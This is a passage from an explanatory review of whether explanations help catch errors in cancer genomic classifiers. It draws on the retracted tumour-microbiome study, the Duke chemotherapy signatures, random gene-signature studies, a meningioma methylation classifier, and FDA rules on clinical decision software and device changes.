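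An explanation that pointed to a test, such as sequencing *BRAF*, could change this. So could an explanation that the pattern resembled a sample with few tumour cells, because the pathologist could return to the slide and estimate their share. Both would give the pathologist something to check, as the written reasoning seems to have done for radiologists. A pathway-level explanation of the kind Bektaş and Gönen describe would be harder to check, because a pathologist will recognise the pathway's name but can't usually see on a slide whether it is active.

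Researchers could test all this with existing methods. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), the investigators shuffled the explanations that accompanied suggested insulin doses, so that features appeared with other features' contributions. Clinicians then made dosing decisions without knowing that the explanations were faulty. A similar trial could give two groups of pathologists the same methylation results, some of them wrong, with genuine explanations for one group and shuffled explanations for the other. If both groups accepted the wrong results equally often, the genuine explanations would not be helping pathologists catch errors.

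## Can an explanation reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing?

The clinicians in those experiments judged one case at a time, usually within minutes. Researchers who have the data, the code and several months are better placed to discover that a model is faulty, and the scientific case for interpretable models depends mostly on their ability to do so. The argument is that if researchers could see which inputs a classifier uses, they would notice when it scored well for reasons unrelated to cancer.

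A classifier can learn the wrong thing in many ways. Samples processed on the same machine, with the same reagent or in the same week tend to give slightly more similar measurements, which is known as a batch effect. This does little harm when every batch contains a mixture of tumour types. But if one hospital supplies all the tumours of one type, a classifier can identify the type from that hospital's batch effect. Information about the correct answer can also get into the inputs, for example through software meant to clean the data, which is known as label leakage. People also mix up labels, and a classifier trained on wrong labels will learn the errors.

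Cross-validation offers little protection against shortcuts, because the held-out samples come from the same hospitals and have passed through the same software as the training samples. A shortcut that works in training therefore works in testing too.

Outside researchers have found serious errors in two famous sets of cancer classifiers. The inquiry into one set began with a look at its inputs, but in the other, the inputs people looked at made the classifier seem more trustworthy than it was.

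### The cancer microbiome classifier

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) reported that traces of bacteria and viruses could be used to identify which cancer a patient has. The study used 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour sequencing data. Sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so data from a tumour can include fragments from microbes.

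The team took the short sequences, called reads, that had not matched the human genome. They compared these with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes and counted the reads for each genus. They then adjusted the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres, a step called normalisation, and trained a classifier for each cancer to separate it from all the others. Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. The work led to a start-up company, Micronoma, and other papers cited it 610 times.

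Poore and colleagues had put online the lists of genera that the classifiers relied on, and these lists gave the first public sign of a problem. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, looked up where the top-ranked organisms live.

| Cancer | Most important genus | Usual host or habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenocortical carcinoma | *Hepandensovirus* | Crustaceans |
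| Bladder cancer | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Cervical cancer | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon cancer | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate cancer | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents on the sea floor |

Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) quotes the reaction to the first entry from Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University who worked on a second critique: "Well, that's a shrimp virus!"

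The accuracy figures also deserved more suspicion than they received. Adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, accounted for only 79 of the 18,116 samples, so labelling every sample as not having this cancer would be correct 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer noted that, after the strictest removal of contaminants, only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than always answering "no" in this way.

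The adrenocortical classifier, one of the five, found 96% of the cases. Its most important input was the shrimp virus, with a score of 9,431 against 973 for the next genus. The liver cancer classifier did no better than the rule that ignores the data, and only 40% of the samples it called liver cancer were liver cancer. Anyone who judged the two by their top input alone would still have preferred the liver cancer classifier, because its top genus contains the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of liver cancer.

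### How the answer got into the inputs

Two months later, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) explained where the strange organisms had come from and reported two separate faults.

The first fault inflated the microbial counts. Software that matches reads to the human genome misses some human reads, and in the three cancers Gihawi and colleagues checked, between 1.4 and 3.3 million were left in the average sample. Many draft bacterial genomes also contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Poore and colleagues' database included such drafts but not the human genome, so a leftover human read could match only a microbe. They counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus* in one bladder tumour, whereas Gihawi and colleagues counted one using a database of complete genomes that included the human genome. Across the bladder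 samples, 98.5% of the original counts that Gihawi and colleagues compared with their own were at least ten times too high.

The second fault was that normalising the counts added information about cancer type to the data. Poore and colleagues had used Voom-SNM. Voom was designed for gene expression data, where most genes show at least some activity, and it turns zeros into other numbers. Only one of the 17,625 samples in the processed data had any *Hepandensovirus* reads, and it had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical carcinomas had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore find 90% of these cancers by selecting samples at or below that value, although none of them had any reads from the virus.

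A classifier can separate two groups using any consistent difference, however small. The differences in these values, about 0.006, could therefore matter, although Poore and colleagues had argued in an earlier reply that they were too small.

Gihawi and colleagues then ran a test worth copying. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values for the same entries, and trained classifiers on them using Poore and colleagues' own code. The median classifier correctly identified 94% of tumours of its target type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of 32 cancer types, the classifiers matched or outperformed the published ones. Since the raw counts held no information about any cancer, the normalisation must have created the entire signal.

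They could not say exactly which step had introduced information about cancer type into the data. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point to how the cancers were distributed among sequencing centres. Ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina, and Washington University's centre handled just four types. An adjustment based on the centre therefore depends partly on the cancer type.

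### The defence and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), writing that they had never given the normalisation software the cancer type. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' account, because the software would not need to be given the cancer type if the sequencing centre largely indicated it.

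Their better argument came from dividing the data by sequencing centre and training classifiers within each one, once on the raw counts and once on the normalised counts. Both versions performed equally well and relied on similar genera. If normalisation had created the whole signal, the classifiers trained on raw counts should have done worse. The blank-data test shows that normalisation could produce accurate classifiers without any microbes, but it used only genera that were almost absent from the data, so it doesn't show that all the published classifiers worked this way.

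However, equal performance on raw counts does not establish that the counts were of microbes, since human reads misclassified as microbial would affect both versions. Sepich-Poore and colleagues replied that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human sequence. That is still around 600 genomes, and human reads from thousands of samples could be wrongly matched to each of them. They also repeated the work with cleaner databases and reported that the cancers still differed.

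*Nature*'s editors sent the criticisms and the replies to expert reviewers and retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The editors wrote that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". A later recount of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, found that many of the published counts were more than 1,000 times too high. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a paper that had used the data to predict survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. Zhu and colleagues report that some links between microbes and cancer, such as human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, hold up under stricter analysis.

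This is the best real example of an explanation exposing a faulty cancer classifier. Gihawi and colleagues say the odd genera led them to look more closely, but that implausibility alone "was not a fatal flaw". They needed the raw reads, the normalised values and the original code to find out what had gone wrong.

Similar lists also failed to alarm many people who saw them. More than a dozen studies reused the data, and one published a 15-microbe signature for breast cancer survival that included *Methanothermus*, which lives in very hot water at deep-sea vents. The names had been public for more than three years before the critiques appeared. Readers can recognize an implausible input only if they know what it is or look it up.

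### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to match patients to chemotherapy drugs. They started with cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes, and picked the lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug. They then chose the genes whose expression differed most between the two groups and used this set of genes, called a signature, to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond.

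Duke used these signatures to guide treatment in three clinical trials for breast and lung cancer. By July 2010, the trials had enrolled 127 patients, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012).

The signature for the drug cisplatin came with a persuasive explanation. Cisplatin kills cells by damaging their DNA, and the published gene list included *ERCC1* and *ERCC4*, which help cells repair DNA. The Duke group pointed out that cancer cells were already known to resist cisplatin by repairing the damage, so a specialist who inspected the list would have found the kind of genes that theory predicted.

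Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had colleagues who wanted to use the method, so they tried to reproduce it. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe how they reconstructed the cisplatin signature:

1. They plotted the published entries across 30 cell lines, using the 43 of 45 for which the data had measurements, and saw no clear separation between sensitive and resistant lines.
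2. They moved every entry down one row in the data table, and the lines separated clearly. Someone had apparently misaligned the gene names and the measurements by one row.
3. They worked out which cell lines the Duke group must have used, ran the group's own software on them and obtained an exact match for the published plot.
4. They compared the software's 45 entries with the published list. After the one-row correction, 41 agreed.

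The four entries that did not agree were two for *ERCC1*, one for *ERCC4* and one for another DNA repair gene. The Duke group had cited these genes as evidence that the signature made biological sense. The software had not selected any of them, and two of the entries came from a different chip than the one used in the experiment, so the data contained no measurements for those two.

This real case resembles the invented report in the first section, which included a plausible but false line about CpG islands. Experts saw a list of inputs and were impressed by entries that the model did not use.

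Even a correct gene list would not have revealed other errors. For the drug pemetrexed, the Duke group had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", so the signature would tend to recommend the drug to patients it would not help. Swapping the labels does not change which genes best separate the two groups, so the list would look the same. Baggerly and Coombes found the error by going back to the original measurements of how each cell line had responded.

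They found a similar reversal for doxorubicin, partly because the cell line NCI/ADR-RES, named for its resistance to that drug, was in the sensitive group. The 122 patient samples used to test the doxorubicin signature included only 84 distinct samples. One of them appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

A study of two drug combinations for breast cancer also had a batch effect. The laboratory had processed samples from the two treatment groups on different dates and different scanners, so nobody could separate the effect of treatment from that of processing. The study's best predictor had a published AUC of 0.943. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, with 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Baggerly and Coombes' closest reconstruction had an AUC of 0.348, worse than guessing.

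### Why the first review missed it

Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly reported to Duke that the samples used to validate the cisplatin and pemetrexed signatures were mislabelled. The university's leaders did not pass his report on to the reviewers because they worried that it might bias them. The reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", though they said they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate it. Duke restarted the trials in February 2010.

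The National Cancer Institute later obtained data and code for the cisplatin signature, could not reproduce the results, and asked Duke for the original records. William Barry, a statistician at Duke, then compared the source measurements of drug sensitivity with those the investigators had supplied and found that they differed. The signature's predictions matched the altered measurements but not the source measurements. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011, and the journals retracted the main papers.

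Such a check has to compare each patient's label with the hospital's records, because the totals can be right even when individual labels are wrong. One of the corrupted datasets held 133 breast cancer samples, with the correct totals of 34 patients who had responded to treatment and 99 who had not. But 12 responders were labelled as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders, which left the totals unchanged. The signature seemed to work with the wrong labels, but failed once they were corrected.

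The Duke group had published gene lists and software, and each signature used a few dozen genes, so the signatures were not black boxes in the usual sense. Outsiders could find the errors because they had access to the data and code, which is a matter of transparency. Baggerly and Coombes remark that doctors may have an intuition about how a single marker should behave, but must take a 50-gene signature on faith.

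### When a sensible gene list proves little

The *ERCC* genes were convincing because they fitted a known mechanism. But it is easy to find a gene list that both fits a mechanism and predicts patient outcomes. Venet, Dumont and Detours tested this in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011), using data on 295 Dutch women with breast cancer.

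"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" first tested three gene signatures that had no connection with cancer. One came from blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had been bullied by other mice, and one from skin cells in different parts of the body. All three were significantly associated with how long women with breast cancer survived.

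They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the signatures (60%) did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90% were significantly associated with survival at p < 0.05, where one would expect 5%. Even a single gene picked at random had a 26% chance of meeting that threshold.

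The reason is mostly cell division. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and thousands of genes become more or less active as cells divide. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes whose activity in normal tissue rises and falls with that of *PCNA*, a standard marker of dividing cells. In the breast tumours, 58% of measured genes correlated with this index. When they removed its influence from the data, most of the published signatures lost nearly all their predictive power. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove that influence, because many other genes also track cell division.

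A researcher who derives a gene signature from stem cells and finds that it predicts survival may conclude that stem cells drive breast cancer, when the signature only measures how fast the tumor cells divide. The prediction can still be correct and useful to a doctor, but the explanation is wrong, and a list of genes with a plausible biological story would not reveal the error.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a defence of one such signature, objects that this comparison makes random genes look more predictive than they are. A real signature predicts in a stated direction, for example that high activity means a worse outcome, while Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction. The paper estimates that requiring the right direction would cut the number of random successes by a factor of two, or by four for signatures that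 mix rising and falling genes. Venet and colleagues found that 77% of random sets, matched in size to a large public collection of signatures, were significantly associated with outcome. A quarter of that is still 19%, nearly four times the rate expected by chance.

The same defence includes a better objection, that a genuine signature must work in several independent groups of patients, whereas the three odd signatures were tested in only one. It draws on a test in which signatures fitted by computer to one group had very strong associations there but were useless in others. But Venet and colleagues had also repeated their main comparison in a second group of about 380 women, where at most 31% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* describes a later test of 48,000 random sets on the original Dutch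 patients, with results that support those of Venet and colleagues.

Breast cancer may be an extreme case. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* tested more than 5 million random signatures for the most common pancreatic cancer. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those were significant in a fourth. With so many attempts, a few signatures will pass three tests by luck, and testing in each new group rules out more of them.

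### Equally good lists that share few genes

Many genes carry the same information, as neighbouring CpG sites do, so two teams can build equally accurate signatures with few genes in common. Venet and colleagues cite comparisons in which several breast cancer signatures predicted outcome about equally well, though they were based on very different biological ideas. According to the pancreatic study, published gene lists overlap so little because so many random signatures work.

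Two teams that each select genes associated with breast cancer outcome can expect little overlap between their lists. In an analysis by Ein-Dor and colleagues, cited by Venet and colleagues, 1,234 of 5,852 genes were associated with outcome. If two teams each chose 70 of those 1,234 genes at random, they would share about four on average (70 × 70 / 1,234). Real teams don't choose at random, but small differences between their patients can change which of many similar genes rank highest.

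Whether a gene appears on an explanation's list is therefore only weak evidence of whether it matters. Two lists can seem to support different theories of the disease even when the genes on them measure the same thing, and a biologist who reads only one list has no way of knowing this.

### What a methylation classifier detects in meningioma

Meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, is the most common tumour that starts inside the skull in adults. The Heidelberg classifier divides meningiomas into six classes that differ in how dangerous they are. Maas, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A microenvironment-determined risk continuum refines subtyping in meningioma*, found that part of the signal it uses comes from non-tumour cells, although one would naturally assume that it only recognises different kinds of tumour cell.

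They first tallied the methylation sites the random forest used to separate each class from the rest. Because a site's name gives little indication of why it is useful, they also stained 120 meningiomas for CD68, a protein found in macrophages, which are immune cells that move into tumours. Most of the sites that distinguished ben-1, a low-risk class, had little methylation in ben-1 tumours, and methylation at these sites was lower in tumours with more CD68. This is what one would expect if macrophages lack methylation at those sites and ben-1 tumours contain many macrophages.

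Separate measurements supported this reading. Maas and colleagues measured gene activity in 44,266 individual cell nuclei from 26 tumours and found that macrophages were scarcer in more aggressive tumours. They also used a statistical method to split the methylation data of 4,502 meningiomas into thirteen patterns, six typical of tumour cells and seven of other cells. The benign classes formed tighter groups on the patterns from other cells, and the intermediate and malignant classes did so on the tumour-cell patterns.

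Maas and colleagues warn that a correlation between useful sites and macrophages may not correspond directly to a biological process, and they say only that the classifier "may rely on" signals from surrounding cells. They saw a similar pattern across the 184 classes of brain tumour and control tissue but could not identify the exact features involved.

Whether the classifier has learned the wrong thing depends on how people interpret its result. Unlike the shrimp virus, macrophages are really present in the patient's tumour, and earlier studies have confirmed that the classes help to predict outcome, so a doctor can still use them to assess risk. But a scientist who treats ben-1 and the malignant class as separate diseases with different origins may be mistaken. Maas and colleagues argue that meningiomas with a mutation in the gene *NF2*, which include both classes, lie along a continuum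 instead. If macrophages are unevenly spread through a tumour, two samples from the same patient could also receive different classes, though Maas and colleagues did not test this.

This result is more encouraging for explanation than the gene lists, because looking at the inputs led to something new and useful. Maas and colleagues then developed a simpler tissue-staining test that laboratories without methylation arrays can use. But they used the list of sites only to decide where to look, and the inspection itself required stained tissue, single-nucleus sequencing and thousands of extra tumours.

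### Which errors the inputs can reveal

Inspection works best when an input's identity alone shows that something is wrong. The other errors in these cases left the list of inputs looking normal, or even improved it.

| Error | Can a list of inputs reveal it? | How to confirm or find it |
|---|---|---|
| An input that should not be in the sample, such as a seaweed bacterium | Yes, if the reader knows what it is | Return to the raw data |
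| A batch effect or leaked label spread over ordinary genes or sites | Rarely | Test within one laboratory, on blank data and on patients from elsewhere |
| Swapped or altered labels | No | Compare with the original records |
| Duplicated samples | No | Compare the samples with each other |
| A published list that the model did not produce | No | Rerun the code |
| A real signal with the wrong story attached, such as cell division | Sometimes | Compare with random gene sets and measure the suspected cause |

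The microbiome classifier's error was unusually easy to spot because each input was an organism with a known habitat, so a shrimp virus looked out of place. In a methylation classifier, every CpG site on the array belongs in a human sample. If faulty normalisation had marked each tumour type in methylation data, the highest-ranked inputs would have been ordinary human sites, some of them probably near genes that researchers have already linked to cancer. The same is true of gene expression. For both kinds of data, a developer would do better to repeat Gihawi and colleagues' blank-data test, or to check whether the classifier's inputs can also predict which laboratory handled the sample, than to rely on the ranking.

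All this assumes the list is accurate. The microbiome critics used the classifiers' own importance scores, but a post-hoc explanation may be wrong about what the model used.

Testing a classifier on new patients can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought to look for, which inspection seldom does. A classifier that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner should do worse on tumours from a hospital with a different scanner. The test will miss the shortcut if the new hospital shares the flaw, or if someone has corrupted the new data too. Duke's signatures seemed to have passed tests on independent patients, but in the breast cancer set they passed because 24 of the 133 patients had the wrong label.

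## Does United States law require a genomic classifier to be explainable?

Developers of interpretable models often make a legal argument as well as a scientific one, saying that regulators will not accept a model nobody can explain. *Prostate-VarBench* (Arellano Tavara, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) states that "regulatory frameworks demand explainable AI for medical devices". The paper's model classifies mutations found in prostate cancer as benign, harmful or uncertain, and records which inputs it weighted most in each case.

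Two documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, are cited on this question. One is a set of principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, and the other is a draft guidance from January 2025. Neither has the force of law, so neither creates a legal requirement that a classifier be explainable.

US device law exempts some software whose reasoning a doctor can check from FDA oversight, but the exemption does not cover software that interprets sequencing data. Many genomic classifiers never go through FDA review anyway, because laboratories develop them for their own use.

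### What the cited documents ask for

Two of the ten principles in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the British regulator's copy of the joint text, concern explanation. Under the first, when a person works with the model, developers should consider "the human interpretability of the model outputs", with the emphasis on how well the person and the model perform together. Because this principle concerns the model's outputs, a calibrated score could count as interpretable even if nobody can follow the model that produced it.

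The other principle lists information that users should receive, such as the intended use, performance in different groups of patients, training data and known limitations. It includes the basis for decision-making only "when available", so a developer without one can still follow the principle.

An international group of regulators has since revised the list, and FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now directs developers to the revision. The new version, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), omits the phrase about human interpretability. Developers should instead consider whether users understand the outputs and their limitations, and whether users might rely too much on the device. Users should receive the basis for an output "to the extent possible", which is slightly firmer than "when available" because it implies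 some effort. The new concern about over-reliance fits the experiments with clinicians, in which explanations did little to stop people from following a faulty model.

In FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the three original regulators define "logic" as information about how a device reached a result, and "explainability" as how far someone can explain that logic in a way people understand. They treat both as parts of transparency and call it valuable to provide the logic when it is "available and easily understood". Taken literally, this wouldn't cover a list of 10,000 CpG sites, because the list isn't easily understood.

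The second document that Arellano Tavara and colleagues cite, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is closer to their concern. The FDA acknowledges that users can find AI devices hard to understand, because many models are opaque and rely on correlations that "may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". Many genomic classifiers fit this description. The FDA does not call for interpretable models, but it recommends designing for transparency, which it defines as making important information accessible and comprehensible, and checking performance in different groups of patients.

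A manufacturer applying to sell a device should describe its inputs and outputs, how it uses AI to achieve its purpose, who will use it, and how much it automates compared with current care. The FDA adds that its reviewers may request more information about a particular device, so they could ask how a classifier reaches its results. A manufacturer with an interpretable model would find that question easier to answer.

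The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA notes that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. The draft has also waited a long time to be finalised, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its lower-priority list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

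The FDA's labelling regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body, is binding and requires the manufacturer to "explain" concisely the chemical, physical, physiological or biological principles of the procedure. The label must also give the test's limitations and performance. For a methylation test, a manufacturer could probably meet the explanation requirement by describing the bisulfite treatment, the array and the comparison with reference tumours. The regulation does not require reasons for an individual patient's result.

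### The exemption for software that doctors can check

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet all four of the Act's conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the FDA's current interpretation of those conditions. The FDA issued it on January 29, 2026, to replace a version from earlier that month.

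| Condition | What the software must do | What can disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Avoid analyzing medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostics, or patterns and signals from other measuring systems | Reading a scan, a heart trace or a DNA sequence |
| Information | Display, analyze or print medical information | Working from signals instead of results, records or guidelines |
| Recommendation | Support a health professional's decision | Giving one specific diagnosis or instruction, or advising patients directly |
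| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Undisclosed inputs, poorly described data or an urgent decision |

The condition on independent review is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by providing a plain-language account of the software's general approach, the data behind it and the results of its validation. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data represent their patients. The software should also show relevant patient information and flag any missing or corrupted inputs. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

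Most of this is about transparency, but the FDA goes further and says that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, software uses a patient's record and mammography report to list options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the FDA would still treat it as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs or shown that the validation data were independent, and the doctor has no way to learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

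A feature attribution could supply those variables, but the FDA's guidance includes no test of whether the model used the variables named. The guidance suggests usability testing in some cases, which could show that doctors understand an explanation but not that it accurately describes how the model reached its result. The invented report in the first section might pass such a test despite its false statement about CpG islands.

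The FDA has also become less demanding about disclosure. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), by Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, compares the January 2026 text with the 2022 version. The two lawyers call the older disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet" and welcome the new advice to avoid information overload and describe the method at a level that suits the user. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety. The FDA made the changes without seeking public comment.

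Software for urgent decisions fails the condition on independent review no matter what it discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its output. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, which grows under time pressure. Most tumour classification is not urgent, but some teams now sequence and classify brain tumours during surgery.

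### A classifier that reads mutations

To see how the conditions work together, suppose a developer rebuilds the glioma model from the first section, which uses clinical details and the mutations in 246 genes, as a scoring table. Each mutation adds or subtracts points for each of three tumour types, and the report lists the points so that a pathologist can redo the sum by hand.

With a good description of its data and validation, this version should meet the condition on independent review. It could also meet the condition on recommendations if it returned a ranked list of tumour types, because the FDA accepts prioritised lists of diagnostic options. A single named type would count as a specific diagnostic output, but the FDA has said it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

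The scoring table fails the condition on inputs because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns, along with the files that list how a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Software that works out the clinical implications of such a file is analyzing a pattern, so it remains a device. One FDA example is software that reads such a file and recommends approved treatments, which is a device regardless of how well a doctor could follow its reasoning.

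Arellano Tavara and colleagues' model would be in the same position if a hospital used it on patients' sequencing results. They chose an interpretable design partly with regulators in mind, but that design would not exempt the model from device law.

Their results also show why a reviewer needs more than a record of inputs. The category assigned by AlphaMissense, another AI system that predicts whether a mutation is harmful, had 12.8% of the total importance, the second-largest share. AlphaMissense had also supplied the answers treated as correct for 43.3% of the mutations in the data. A reviewer could see from the record that the model relied on AlphaMissense, but would need the description of the data, which Arellano Tavara and colleagues provide, to find out that for many mutations the model was learning to reproduce AlphaMissense's answers.

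Some software that uses genetic results does qualify for the exemption. In one of the FDA's examples, a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in the gene *EGFR*, and the software lists the lung cancer drugs approved for use with that test. In another, the software takes a patient's *BRCA1* status from the medical record, combines it with her family history and earlier mammograms, and suggests more frequent screening. In both cases, someone has already turned the raw data into a result that doctors know how to use.

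The developer of the glioma model might therefore ask pathologists to type in the 246 gene results from a laboratory report. It is unclear whether this would work. The FDA counts a single, clinically meaningful result as medical information, but acknowledges a continuum between one measurement and many. It also wants the relevance of the information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", and some of the 246 genes might not meet that standard. Similarly, software that predicts heart disease loses its favourable treatment when it adds genetic variants without established relevance. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), marks that version as failing the conditions on both inputs and information.

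This preference for accepted inputs is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it favours software whose inputs experts already recognise and hardly addresses how the software combines them.

### The same rules applied to a methylation array

The FDA's guidance does not mention methylation, so a developer has to reason by analogy. The brightness values from an array scanner closely match one of the FDA's descriptions of a signal, a "photometric response generated by an assay and instrument" that software may process into a clinical result.

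Sequencing software converts light into DNA letters before anyone looks for mutations, and the FDA still counts the resulting files as patterns. A developer could therefore raise only a weak objection that the classifier receives beta values calculated by another program rather than the brightness values themselves.

A better objection is that a methylation array doesn't produce a "pattern", which the FDA defines as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements". The definition generally excludes measurements taken at separate moments, such as a blood pressure reading at a clinic visit, and an array also measures one sample on one occasion. But so does a sequencing test on a tumour, and an array's hundreds of thousands of readings are "multiple" in the ordinary sense.

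One could also argue that an array sold only for research is not an in vitro diagnostic. This probably wouldn't help either, because the condition also covers other systems that take measurements for a medical purpose, including those that work on tissue samples.

A methylation classifier is therefore very likely to fail the condition on inputs, even if doctors can follow every step of its calculation. The law would treat the single-layer crossNN model and the Heidelberg random forest alike. This is somewhat reasonable, because a doctor can check a treatment recommendation against the guideline it came from but has no similar way to check a beta value.

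### When an opaque result was the reason for oversight

Ten years before the Cures Act, the FDA had already linked oversight to whether a doctor could check a result. In September 2006, it published a draft policy on "in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays", which combine several measurements into one result for a patient. Under the revised draft of July 2007, a test fell into this group if its result was a classification or score that the user could not independently derive or verify.

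The FDA had long not reviewed most laboratory-developed tests, but it proposed to review genomic classifiers. Doctors learn in training what a high potassium level means, but not what a score from 70 genes means, so they have to trust the developer's explanation of the score.

The draft treated opacity as a reason to ask for evidence, but it did not require developers to make opaque tests transparent. The first tests to go through review show this. In February 2007, the FDA cleared MammaPrint, which the Dutch company Agendia ran in its own laboratory in Amsterdam. The test measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour and classifies the patient as having a low or high risk of the cancer spreading.

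The FDA created a new device category for such tests. Its accompanying guidance asked manufacturers to describe the test and how it calculates its result, and to provide evidence of analytical and clinical performance. The FDA originally cleared Agendia's test only for women under 61 with early breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes, and not for predicting whether a treatment would work. Doctors still could not derive a "high risk" result independently.

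In July 2008, the FDA cleared Pathwork Diagnostics' Tissue of Origin test for tumours whose origin was uncertain. The test compared the activity of more than 1,500 genes in a tumour with their activity in 15 known tumour types and gave a similarity score for each type. Pathologists received much the same kind of result as they do from a methylation classifier today. The evidence for clearance covered how often the test correctly identified tumours of known origin and whether laboratories could reproduce its results.

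The FDA's reliance on performance looks sensible. Venet and colleagues' work on random signatures suggests that a persuasive biological explanation of MammaPrint's 70 genes would have added little to the case for clearing the test.

The agency never finalised the 2007 draft, but the Cures Act takes a similar approach. Under both, a result that a doctor can check may need less oversight than one that a doctor cannot check. A developer might therefore avoid review in some cases by providing an explanation, but does not have to provide one to pass review.

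### Changing the model, and generating the explanation

The FDA authorises a device as the manufacturer described it, but developers retrain classifiers and add new tumour types, as the Heidelberg team has done. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Since December 2022, federal law has provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer specifies future changes and the methods for making and testing them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan, according to the FDA's 2025 draft. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the first version of the agency's guidance on these plans for AI devices to December 2024 and the final version to August 2025.

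For a methylation classifier, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model each year on new cases of the existing tumour types and release the retrained version only if accuracy stays above a set level. Adding a tumour type would be harder to include in the plan because it would change what the test is intended to identify.

Such a plan could also miss a change in the model's reasoning. Retraining might lead a classifier to rely on different CpG sites without changing its accuracy, and a plan that measured only accuracy would allow the release. An explanation written for the old version could then be wrong for the new one, so a manufacturer that prints explanations on its reports would do well to check them as part of the plan.

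In August 2026, the FDA sought feedback on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's definition, which covers models that imitate the structure of their input data to "generate derived synthetic content", such as text or images. This would cover a language model that turned a random forest's scores into a paragraph of reasons, but not the random forest itself, which only assigns a tumour to a class.

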